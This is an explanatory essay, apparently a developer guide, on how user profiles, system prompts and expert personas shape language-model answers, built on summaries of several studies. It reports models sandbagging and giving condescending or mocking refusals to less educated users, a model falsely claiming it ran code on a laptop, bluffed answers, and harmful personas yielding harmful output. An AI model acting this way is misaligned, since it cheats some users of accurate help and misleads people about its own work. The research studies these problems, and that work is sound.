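In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) looked for omissions in advice on quitting smoking. They wrote twelve self-descriptions, combining four ages with three levels of claimed expertise, and placed each before the same four questions. Six models released in 2025 and 2026 answered every combination five times. A program checked each answer for seven kinds of information, including nicotine replacement, prescription medicines, withdrawal symptoms and behavioural therapy. The averages below leave out a question about pregnancy, where the correct advice is different.

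| Model | Facts for novices | Facts for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.17 | 2.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.42 | 3.44 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.30 | 5.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.72 | 4.92 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave experts fewer facts, by 0.53 and 0.34. Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the models treat a claim of expertise as a sign that the user knows the basics. That may suit one of their experts, a 40-year-old pulmonologist, but it is riskier for another, a 16-year-old clinic volunteer who claims to know the clinical literature well. Both asked "How do I quit smoking?", which is a request for the basics.

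Expertise may not be the whole cause of the gap, because the experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history. The program also searched for particular terms, so it would miss a fact stated in other words. Human readers would have to check how much of the gap is real.

Some omissions are correct. Every model named prescription medicines less often to 16-year-olds than to adults. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of answers to teenagers and 88% of answers to 40-year-olds. US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents, so models should not name them as often to adolescents as to adults. A content check has to be based on what each reader should be told, rather than on one list for everyone.

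A stated profession can also change how warmly a model writes. In Yao and colleagues' study, speeches for patients with medical degrees expressed less shared feeling than those for patients with a high-school education, though they acknowledged the patient's emotions just as well. A doctor who has just received a cancer diagnosis may want technical language and still need comfort. The size of the effect is uncertain because GPT-4o and Claude, which scored the speeches, often disagreed.

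### The cost of describing the wrong reader

Tailoring an answer closely to one reader can make it worse for everyone else. *Who Are You Explaining To?* tests a system that explains why a program predicted that someone has diabetes or is at risk of a stroke, with separate versions for patients, clinicians and data scientists. The patient version leaves out the measured values and gives more prominence to things a patient can change, such as body mass index, and less to things like age. It correctly conveyed whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction for only about 70% of the factors, compared with practically all of them in the other versions.

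Three language models ranked these explanations against those from other systems, once for each audience. A statistical model turned the rankings into scores, with 0 for an average system. A system with score s should beat an average one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The patient version scored +6.27 in the rankings for patients and −4.88 in the rankings for data scientists. Those scores correspond to winning about 99.8% and 0.8% of comparisons with an average system.

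Generic explanations ranked near the middle for every audience, so they are the safer choice when the reader is unknown. If the reader must be either a patient or a data scientist, the patient version will beat an average system more than half the time only if the reader is more likely to be a patient. These figures measure how often the judges preferred an explanation, not how much harm a bad match would do. The study also surveyed 15 people, but each read only the versions meant for their own group, so it has no human data on how much a mismatch matters.

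### Whether the answer stays correct

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues tested whether a user's education affects how truthfully a model answers. They placed a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, and reported less accurate answers for the uneducated user. They called this *sandbagging*, meaning that a model performs below its ability. The models were not publicly available, and the researchers reported no results without a biography, so it is unclear whether the "very uneducated" biography lowered accuracy or the "very educated" one raised it.

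Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, filled both gaps. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions. Each question came alone or after a biography that indicated the user's education, command of English or country of origin. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clearly significant only for Claude. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers generally fared worst.

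Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 refused them 0.03% of the time and Llama 3 1.83%. In one refusal, Claude said the terminology seemed outside the user's experience of life in a small village, although it answered such questions correctly for other people. The researchers judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. They judged less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users condescending or mocking.

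Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible, because raters who don't know a subject may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions. The mocking replies suggest another explanation. The researchers acknowledge that many of the biographies were exaggerated, and a model that continues a caricature may write the kind of reply that would follow it in a story. If so, a plain statement such as "I left school at sixteen" might have a much smaller effect.

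An attempt to replicate the 2022 result failed. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested six models on 750 hand-checked reasoning questions. Accuracy was about 1% lower with either biography than with none, and it differed by only 0.1% between the educated and uneducated users. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were tested in both 2024 studies, so a change of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The choice of questions may explain more of it. Each TruthfulQA question has a familiar wrong answer, whereas logic and arithmetic problems usually have no wrong answer that people with little schooling are known to believe.

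Evidence on newer models mostly concerns the completeness and quality of responses. Yousefi and colleagues (2026) found that a user's stated identity still affects which facts they get, though experts generally got fewer than novices. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found that 34 open-weight models gave lower-quality responses to less fluent prompts on writing tasks, though fluency is a cue that users don't state. Neither study establishes whether current models make more factual errors when a user reports having little education. A developer whose users might mention their schooling should test for this with questions that have common wrong answers.

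### Whether matching the reader helps

An answer can match a reader's stated level on every automatic measure without being more useful. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested usefulness with a timed exam. Users of a business software platform answered two sets of eight questions. They had ten minutes for each set and could consult an AI assistant. For one set, the assistant adapted to the user's expertise, which the researchers had estimated from the user's role and experience. It gave novices simpler words, more detail and step-by-step directions, and gave experts shorter, more technical answers.

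On questions where people consulted the assistant, the average score rose from 58.1% to 62.0%. Novices' scores rose from 49.2% to 56.0% and experts' from 68.3% to 74.2%, while intermediate users' scores fell from 56.3% to 51.3%. These figures come from only 13 people, four or five at each level, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Participants rated the adapted assistant as slightly more helpful, but also found it more mentally demanding and harder to understand. When four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit, they found the adapted version easier to understand in 86% of cases. They welcomed the long explanations that had slowed them down in the exam once they had time to read them. A description of what the reader knows is therefore incomplete without some indication of how much time they have.

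In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) studied more people, under less time pressure. Forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions while investigating topics in chemistry, computer science and business. For each question, they rated their own expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. They then received an ordinary answer and one written for the level they had reported, and rated their satisfaction with both. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for those written for the student's level.

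In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated new answers from a GPT-5.3 model to 522 of their earlier questions. The table shows their average satisfaction when the model had no information about their expertise and when it had the level they had reported.

| Reported level | Level unknown | Level known |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.60 | 4.08 |
| Beginner | 3.49 | 4.15 |
| Intermediate | 3.66 | 3.67 |
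| Proficient | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| Expert | 3.52 | 4.28 |

Intermediate users gained almost nothing. The prompt for them may have given the model less to act on than a request to write for a novice or an expert. Another possible explanation is that the model already writes for intermediate readers by default, but then intermediate users should have rated the ordinary answers noticeably higher than other users did, and their ratings were only slightly higher.

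The instructions may also account for some of the overall improvement, because the adapted prompts included guidance on detail and terminology as well as the user's level. The study didn't test prompts that gave the wrong level. If people also preferred answers written for a randomly chosen level, clearer guidance would explain the gain better than a correct match would. Higher satisfaction also doesn't show that people learned more, and the participants were all from a fairly uniform group of students.

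The students' ratings of their own expertise varied from question to question, even within one subject, so a fixed line such as "I am a chemist" would often misstate what someone knows. Park and colleagues also had a model estimate expertise from the wording of each question and the rhythm of the user's typing. Answers based on these estimates satisfied people about as well as answers based on their own ratings, but the model had ten earlier questions from the same person to learn from, each labeled with the level they had reported.

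Without such examples, the wording of a question can be a misleading sign of the user's expertise. Novices in the timed exam often copied the exam's phrasing, so their questions were longer and contained more jargon than the experts' questions. An assistant that judged expertise from those features would have given novices the shortest and most technical answers. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports that models' estimates of a user's expertise on a given question change from one run to the next, and recommends asking the user. The interface could also let users adjust answers themselves. Thirteen of the 16 people in Panigrahi and August's study liked having a slider that changed the complexity of an answer after they had seen it.

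### When someone else turns up

A system prompt can describe the typical user accurately and still be wrong about the person typing. In informal tests from 2026, a system prompt described one kind of user while another AI model played someone who clearly didn't fit that description. One prompt told DeepSeek v4 Pro to be a friendly helper for young children and to use very simple words. The user then discussed maternity leave, a reduced household income and a disagreement over investments. DeepSeek's written reasoning described these as adult matters but still included a plan to use an analogy suitable for a child.

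Llama 3.3 70B was told that the user was a novice cook and kept to that level even after the user explicitly asked for something else. DeepSeek did change its approach in a conversation where the system prompt had wrongly described the user as an expert cardiologist. In general, the models seemed more likely to revise an assumption about skill than one about age, perhaps because people with unexpected skills tend to ask for more advanced material. The tests covered only 16 scenarios with Llama and seven with DeepSeek, and the simulated users sometimes asked outright for a different level, so the results show that models can fail to adjust but not how often they do.

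The wording of the system prompt may contribute to the problem. Many system prompts both describe the user ("The user is a child") and tell the model how to write ("Use very simple words"). Later messages can give the model evidence that the description is wrong, but the instruction still applies. A model can therefore correctly infer that the user is an adult and still write for a child.

Ignoring the mismatch is sometimes right. A children's service may want its safety rules to apply even when a message seems to come from an adult, because a child can pretend to be a parent. But the model can follow those rules without explaining investments to an adult as if they were seven. A developer can specify which instructions depend on the reader and which always apply.

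### Rewriting a prompt

Suppose a hospital sets up a chatbot to help its staff answer questions about quitting smoking. A first attempt at the system prompt might be:

> You help hospital staff with questions about quitting smoking. The users are experts. Be concise and technical.

This invites the model to leave out basic facts, and gives no guidance for a patient who finds the chatbot. A better version would be:

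> You help hospital staff with questions about quitting smoking. Most users know common drug names, but few specialise in nicotine addiction, so explain specialist terms briefly. Where relevant, cover nicotine replacement, prescription medicines, behavioural support and withdrawal symptoms, even if the user probably knows about them. Follow current clinical guidance for people who are pregnant or under 18. If the user does not seem to be a clinician, use everyday words but keep the same facts. If you can't tell whether the user is a clinician and the answer depends on it, ask.

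The list of required topics follows what Yousefi and colleagues call a *factual floor*, a set of facts that every user should get when they are relevant, whatever the tone or vocabulary. Their version narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults in how often the models named prescription medicines by 25 to 62 percentage points. But it raised the total number of facts in some models and lowered it in others, by varying amounts, so a prompt that works on one model needs to be tested again on another. Their version also told models not to leave out drug names because of a user's apparent age, which is why the hospital's prompt refers to clinical guidance for under-18s.

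To test the new prompt, the hospital could take about twenty real questions and ask the chatbot each one several times under both prompts. Each question should be asked with no description of the user, and also with the user described as a specialist, a general nurse and a patient's relative, with nothing else changed. A clinician should list the facts each answer needs to contain before reading any of the answers.

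The clinician can then count missing facts and errors separately, so that a short but accurate answer doesn't get the same score as a wrong one. The reading grade should be lower for the relative than for the specialist, while the number of required facts included and the error rate should stay about the same. If the relative's answers are easier to read but omit the prescription medicines, the model has removed content as well as simplifying the style. A few relatives and nurses should also read the answers and explain in their own words what they would do next, since no formula can check whether they understood.

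## Telling the assistant what it is

The hospital's improved prompt describes its readers in detail, but it describes the assistant only as helping staff with their questions. The model has to fill in the rest of the self-profile, including how much the assistant knows about nicotine addiction and whether it should admit when it doesn't know. A developer could add an *expert prompt*, such as "You are a specialist in treating nicotine addiction". This may improve the answers, depending on how the model forms its self-profile and how closely that profile matches the network's actual knowledge.

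### How training selects a character

Marks and colleagues set out their persona selection model in four steps. Pre-training teaches the network a range of personas, which leaves open what the assistant in a dialogue is like. It could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training narrows the range, because each example is evidence about the assistant's character. When developers train the network to give reply y to prompt x, personas that would probably have given that reply become more likely, and the others become less likely:

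new p(a) ∝ old p(a) · p(y | x, a)

Here p(a) is the probability that the assistant is persona a, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Post-training leaves a range of personas, so chance and the details of a conversation still affect which one appears. The last step, a rule of thumb, is to predict what a chatbot will do by asking what the assistant character would do.

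Training examples could determine what the assistant does when it doesn't know an answer. Suppose that after pre-training the assistant is equally likely to be a careful person who admits ignorance or a bluffer who always has an answer. In one training example, the user asks about an obscure athlete and the assistant replies "I don't know". If the careful persona would reply that way 60% of the time and the bluffer 10% of the time, the example raises the careful persona's probability from 50% to 86%. A second such example raises it to 97%. Rewarding confident answers to obscure questions would make the bluffer more likely, even if the raters never meant to encourage bluffing. Real training adjusts the network's weights and doesn't calculate these probabilities, and Marks and colleagues think it is probably too strong to call the two strictly equivalent.

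Narrow training can change the assistant broadly. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, a network trained to use archaic bird names also answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and put the number of US states at 38. People who used those names probably lived at that time, so the training changed the assistant's apparent period as well as its vocabulary. Training on insecure code can also make an assistant express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen when the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it on request isn't evidence of malice.

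Plain descriptions can also shape the self-profile. Berglund and colleagues trained a network on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of it doing so. The network wrote in German when a prompt told it to respond as Pangolin.

The resulting self-profile can be wrong about what the assistant is. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer, and OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the many human personas in the training text. The claim about running code is the most serious, because a user might rely on a test that never took place.

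### Locating the assistant among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside three open-weight models to see how the assistant relates to other characters. They used 275 roles, including lawyer, reviewer, ghost and bard, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the models answered the same 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. The models also answered the questions as themselves.

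A judge model removed answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to give each role a position. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The roles had similar positions along the main direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the way in from the consultants' end, compared with 27% to 50% of the way in from the nearer end on the other leading directions.

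Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activations minus the average across all fully played roles. Steering a model along this axis changes how completely it takes on a role. When Qwen 3 32B was told it was a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. After being steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. So an ordinary prompt that tells a model it is an expert usually adds a role to the default assistant without replacing it.

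To find out where the axis comes from, the researchers used it to steer two pre-trained networks. When completing openings such as "My job is to", the steered networks wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. This supports the persona selection model, since it suggests that the assistant is based largely on human helpers learned in pre-training, and that post-training added its identity as an AI.

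A model's position on the axis also shifts during a conversation. The models stayed near the assistant end when simulated users asked for help with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their inner lives. The latest user message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position. So a user's messages can change the self-profile as well as the user profile. These conversations had no system prompt, and one that clearly described the assistant might have kept the models steadier.

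Drift of this kind can be harmful. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the question. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by setting a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations h lie along the axis v. When this value falls below the threshold τ, the formula adds back the shortfall. Otherwise, it leaves h unchanged. In the two models tested, applying the formula cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

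The axis measures only how closely a persona resembles the default assistant. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, although models playing demons gave more harmful answers. The axis probably misses differences in knowledge too, because a toddler and a wizard could be equally unlike the assistant but ought to know very different things.

### One character or something more

On a rival view, post-training gives the network itself preferences rather than only selecting a character, and the assistant is a part the network plays. Marks and colleagues contrast this with a view of the network as something like an operating system, which runs the assistant but has no aims of its own. They also describe an intermediate view, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching personas. If developers rewarded long conversations, that mechanism could learn to pick whichever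 persona kept the user talking, even though none of the personas had that aim.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's part of a chat, the coin flip in that text favoured the task the assistant preferred, which fits the rival view. The bias appeared across many versions of the prompt. Post-training must have introduced it, because the pre-trained network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave each side of the coin a probability of about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changed the subject when given a list of instructions for making anthrax to continue, although nothing marked the list as part of a chat.

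Other evidence favours the simpler view. Without the usual chat markers, Claude Opus 4.6 responded to a request for a poem about cats by continuing the text as data from a programming notebook, much as a pre-trained network might. Post-trained networks also keep most of their earlier internal features. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of the features were new.

The biased coin doesn't settle the question, because the assistant's traits could carry over to other characters without the network having any preferences. To help settle it, researchers could use steering to suppress the assistant's features, have the model write as a character with different preferences, and repeat the coin test. If the bias vanished, it probably belonged to the assistant character. If it persisted under many different personas, post-training would seem to have changed something more general. They would also need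 to check that the model still understood the prompt, since damage to its abilities could remove the bias too.

Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train the assistant to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob for that topic. Asking about the Olympics and another 2024 event in the same message might reveal which it learned, because Bob wouldn't know about either.

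### What the assistant is supposed to know

A persona can keep a model from giving an answer that its network can produce. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which a system prompt told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student. When asked for the square root of 27, the model replied, "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups." It correctly answered 3√3 when it had no system prompt or was told it was a graduate student.

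The researchers traced the reply to *features*, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for young children and for playing a child strengthened the "I don't know" response. Amplifying just one of them, with no role in the prompt, made the model say it was five years old. The effect also depended on how hard the question was, since the model could still give the square root of 25 while playing a preschooler.

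An assistant can also seem to know more than the network does, and then it may invent an answer. A 2025 study of the same model, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, described part of the mechanism that normally prevents this. The researchers asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't recognise. When it had to complete a sentence about which sport Batkin plays, it wrote "pickleball". In a chat, it said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

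The chat format itself activated "can't answer" features, and the unfamiliar name Batkin strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, and suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made it express uncertainty.

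However, the model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. It declined without intervention when asked about a less famous researcher. The account is incomplete, because many of the effects required unnaturally strong changes to the activations, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

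*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) found similar signals using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder was trained on a pre-trained model, but the features it found also influenced when the chat version refused to answer. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the assistant to use an existing recognition signal to determine when to admit ignorance.

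These findings show that models have some internal information about what they can recall, but not that their statements about their own knowledge are accurate or that a model given a confident persona will use that information. A developer can test both by asking a mixture of questions about real and invented people under several descriptions of the assistant. If the plain assistant answers 5 of 100 questions about invented economists and a "world-leading economist" answers 20, the expert description has increased bluffing. If the plain assistant declines questions that the expert answers correctly, its self-profile understated what the model can recall.

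The developer can also ask for a confidence level with each answer. About 90% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence should be right. The description of the user should stay the same throughout, since a model's estimate of its own knowledge may change depending on who seems to be asking.

### Expert prompts and accuracy

Telling an assistant that it is an expert can raise how much it is supposed to know, but it adds no facts to the network. Early results on whether expert prompts improve accuracy were mixed. In 2023 Salewski and colleagues reported gains on some tasks when models played experts, while Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites several evaluations that found small effects that varied between questions and were hard to predict, including a late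 2025 Wharton School report by Basil and colleagues on expert personas and factual accuracy.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details about the persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. Giving the expert a colourful life story may therefore lead to worse performance than giving only a job title.

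*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reached a more negative conclusion about factual recall. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral 7B was asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It gave the right answer, 35/36, with no persona, but with a mathematics expert persona it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

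Hu and colleagues found that the effect of expert personas on longer written answers varied by task. On a ten-point scale, the personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. They suggest that a persona strengthens what models learn in post-training, such as format and tone, and interferes with recalling facts from pre-training. This explanation is plausible but speculative, because they didn't measure either process inside the models.

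Researchers compared expert personas with personas from unrelated fields. In two models trained on a stronger system's written reasoning, every persona improved scores on reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field. The extra text in the prompt probably caused those gains, so a fair test of an expert persona should compare it with both a persona from an unrelated field and a prompt with no persona.

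### More depth, less clarity

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question with no role, with a short expert label such as "You are an expert economist", and with detailed role prompts chosen from a set of 38. A search program picked the detailed role by its similarity to the question, either alone or with a second model making the final choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt produced each one.

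| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Safety | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.69 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| Short expert label | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.63 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, search only | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Detailed role, search and model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.81 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The overall scores are almost the same because gains in depth offset losses in clarity. The short label had no real effect on accuracy, but raised depth and lowered clarity by about 0.18 each. The best detailed prompts raised depth by nearly 0.3 and lowered clarity by about 0.35. Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed prompts to encourage professional terminology, which may explain much of the extra loss in clarity. The judge may also have given higher depth scores for technical language, and the study included no human ratings.

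Roles helped slightly with requests for advice, where the best detailed prompts scored 4.40 and the plain prompt scored 4.38. They lowered scores by more on questions that asked for an explanation, where the detailed prompts scored 4.32 and the plain prompt scored 4.44. Someone with chest pain may benefit from a doctor's caution and structured questions, while someone asking what a microservice is mostly needs a clear sentence or two.

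Ji and colleagues tested newer models on requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the assistant a role. They compared each request with a copy that omitted the role but kept the same task. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns. The role raised expert depth by about 19 percentage points in the four Qwen3.5 models and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but hardly changed it in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3 70B. The general gains in depth remained after the researchers accounted for length.

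The role also made all eight models worse at following exact instructions, by 17 to 30 points. A program checked whether answers followed rules such as word limits, required keywords and a ban on commas. This result does not necessarily contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that personas improve formatting, because an answer can look better organised to a judge and still break a rule about commas. A role may introduce professional habits that conflict with the user's instructions.

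Ji and colleagues also warn that roles encourage unsupported details such as invented references. On average, the effect was small: scores for avoiding such details fell in six of the eight models, by at most 2.5 points. A judge's checklist score for correctness rose in seven models but fell by 4.6 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge did not look anything up, so these scores are weaker evidence about accuracy than a test with an answer key.

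### Why manner changes more easily than knowledge

An expert prompt can only draw out answers that a network can already produce. Suppose a network can produce the right answers to 80 of 100 questions, and the default assistant gives 78 of them. An expert role can add at most two correct answers, while a preschool role could remove dozens. Style can change much more, because the network can express the same fact in plain or technical words.

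This may also explain why attributing the answers to Professor Smith helped so much in the early TruthfulQA example, since that model's ordinary answers contained many mistakes it could have avoided. Post-training now makes the default assistant similar to consultants and reviewers, so naming another professional probably improves its answers less.

A role can still be useful when it conveys what the user wants from the answer. Asking for feedback from an experienced security engineer tells the model which problems to look for and how thorough to be, which a user may find hard to spell out. A role can also strengthen a behaviour that post-training has already taught. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a "safety monitor" persona raised models' refusal rate on a set of manipulative harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

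### Scoring one question under three roles

One of Xiao and colleagues' questions, "How does raising interest rates actually bring down inflation?", makes a convenient test. It has three conditions: a matching prompt ("You are an expert economist"), a mismatched prompt of the same length ("You are an expert cardiologist"), and no role.

As in the hospital's test, the scoring starts from a list of required facts. The five facts here are that borrowing costs more, people and firms spend less, weaker demand limits price rises, expectations of future inflation fall, and the process takes time. The answers below are invented and shorter than real ones would be. The last column gives the Flesch–Kincaid grade.

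| Role | Answer | Facts | Errors | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Higher rates make loans more expensive, so people and businesses borrow and spend less. With fewer buyers, sellers have less room to raise prices. | 3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Economist | Monetary tightening raises borrowing costs and dampens aggregate demand. Firms lose pricing power, and lower inflation expectations restrain wage growth. | 4 | 0 | 12.5 |
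| Cardiologist | Think of money as blood and the central bank as the doctor. Raising rates lowers the pressure, because people borrow and spend less. | 1 | 0 | 5.3 |

The economist's answer contains one more fact than the plain one but is about six grades harder to read. An economics student might prefer it, but most other people would probably learn more from the plain answer. The cardiologist's answer is the easiest to read and explains the least, because it gives a comparison with blood pressure instead of the link between spending and prices. A single quality score would hide these differences.

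A real test would use many questions, collect several answers to each, and hide the assigned role from the scorers, although a stray reference to blood may reveal the cardiologist. Factual questions with an answer key can measure accuracy separately from depth. If the economist and cardiologist roles improve accuracy or depth equally, the gain probably comes from the extra instruction or the word "expert", not from knowledge of economics.

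The test should also include an exact rule, such as a 60-word limit, and a few questions about papers by invented economists. An expert who ignores the limit or describes a paper that doesn't exist makes the product worse, even if the explanation of interest rates is excellent.

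## Testing whether unstated cues change the answer

Most people who ask a chatbot for help don't describe themselves, but their messages still contain clues. The spelling "colour" suggests what country the user is from, and a complaint about double shifts their income. An *unstated cue* is a feature like these from which a model could guess something about the user. *Implicit personalisation* is a change in the answer caused by such a guess.

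Testing for it takes four steps:

1. Write a request, then make a second version that differs in one cue and asks for the same thing.
2. Make a third version with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a synonym, to see how much the answers vary anyway.
3. Collect many answers to each version, each in a fresh chat.
4. In separate copies of the chats, find out what the model has inferred about the user.

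The third step often takes more answers than people expect. Suppose a model recommends a romance novel in 10 of 20 answers to one version and 14 of 20 answers to the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If the counts were 50 and 70 out of 100, chance would produce such a gap only about one time in 250.

The fourth step is necessary because a model might reply cheerfully to a message with an emoji just to match its tone, without guessing anything about the user. This step needs separate copies of the conversation because asking a model to guess the user's gender brings up gender.

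### What color is a football?

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the user means an American football, which is brown. A user who writes "colour" probably means a soccer ball, which is usually black and white.

In their causal model, a prompt x carries a meaning s and evidence about the user's background b, and both can influence the answer y. The model personalises implicitly if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

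P(y | do(b = b₀)) ≠ P(y | do(b = b₁))

The "do" means that an experimenter sets the background without changing the meaning of the question. Comparing the answers that British and American users receive would not isolate the effect of background, because the two groups ask about different things. British users may get more answers about cricket because they ask about it more.

An experimenter can't easily set b, which is a guess somewhere inside the network. Jin and colleagues therefore use what they call *indirect intervention*. They take many prompts typical of one background, rewrite each in the style of another while preserving its meaning, and compare the model's answers to the two versions. If the answers are scored, they average the score differences within pairs, then reverse the signs of those differences at random many times to see how often chance gives an average as large. When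 they test several backgrounds, they divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons.

The paper applies the method to three problems. In the first, seven models answered 1,650 questions in American and British English, and the paper reports implicit personalisation in all seven. The average similarity between paired answers was 0.83 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to an identical prompt would be.

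The second problem was whether models write worse essays for some users. GPT-4 rewrote 518 essay questions from standard American English into African American English and an imitation of non-native English, and an automatic scorer rated the resulting essays. Six of the seven models had at least one comparison below the significance threshold of 0.017, although the paper concludes that only Alpaca, an early open model, treated the groups differently. The direction of the differences varied between models, so they don't show a consistent disadvantage for either group. Some of the rewriting was also a caricature, with phrases such as "Peopls are never satisfy".

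In the third, the user stated a true or false belief, such as that the earth is round or flat, and then asked a factual question, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4's accuracy was 88.7% after true beliefs and about 7 percentage points lower after false ones. It may have inferred that the user was credulous, but the drop could also have happened without a user profile, because in ordinary text a false statement makes further falsehoods more likely, whoever is reading.

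Indirect intervention varies cues to the user's background while keeping the meaning of the request fixed, but it can also change other features of the wording. Swapping "color" for "colour" changes almost nothing else, whereas rewriting a question in another dialect also changes its formality, rhythm and reading difficulty. When such a rewrite changes the answer, the model may be responding to those features without having guessed anything about the writer.

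### Stereotyped interests

Clues can also build up over a conversation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user introduced themselves, then asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. Some users mentioned things stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users, and others neutral things such as bread. Some also stated their age, gender, race or social class at the start.

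The researchers tested three open models, using linear probes to read the user profile from each model's activations. When users mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% when they mentioned neutral interests. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

The models rarely revealed these guesses when the user asked directly. No model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my race?" Indirect requests revealed more. When a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. But that request forces the model to guess a culture, so the story doesn't show whether the same guess would affect an ordinary answer.

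When users stated their gender but discussed interests associated with another one, the probe still assigned Llama's users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often. Few real users would mention a stereotype in every message for six rounds, so these figures probably overstate the effect in normal use.

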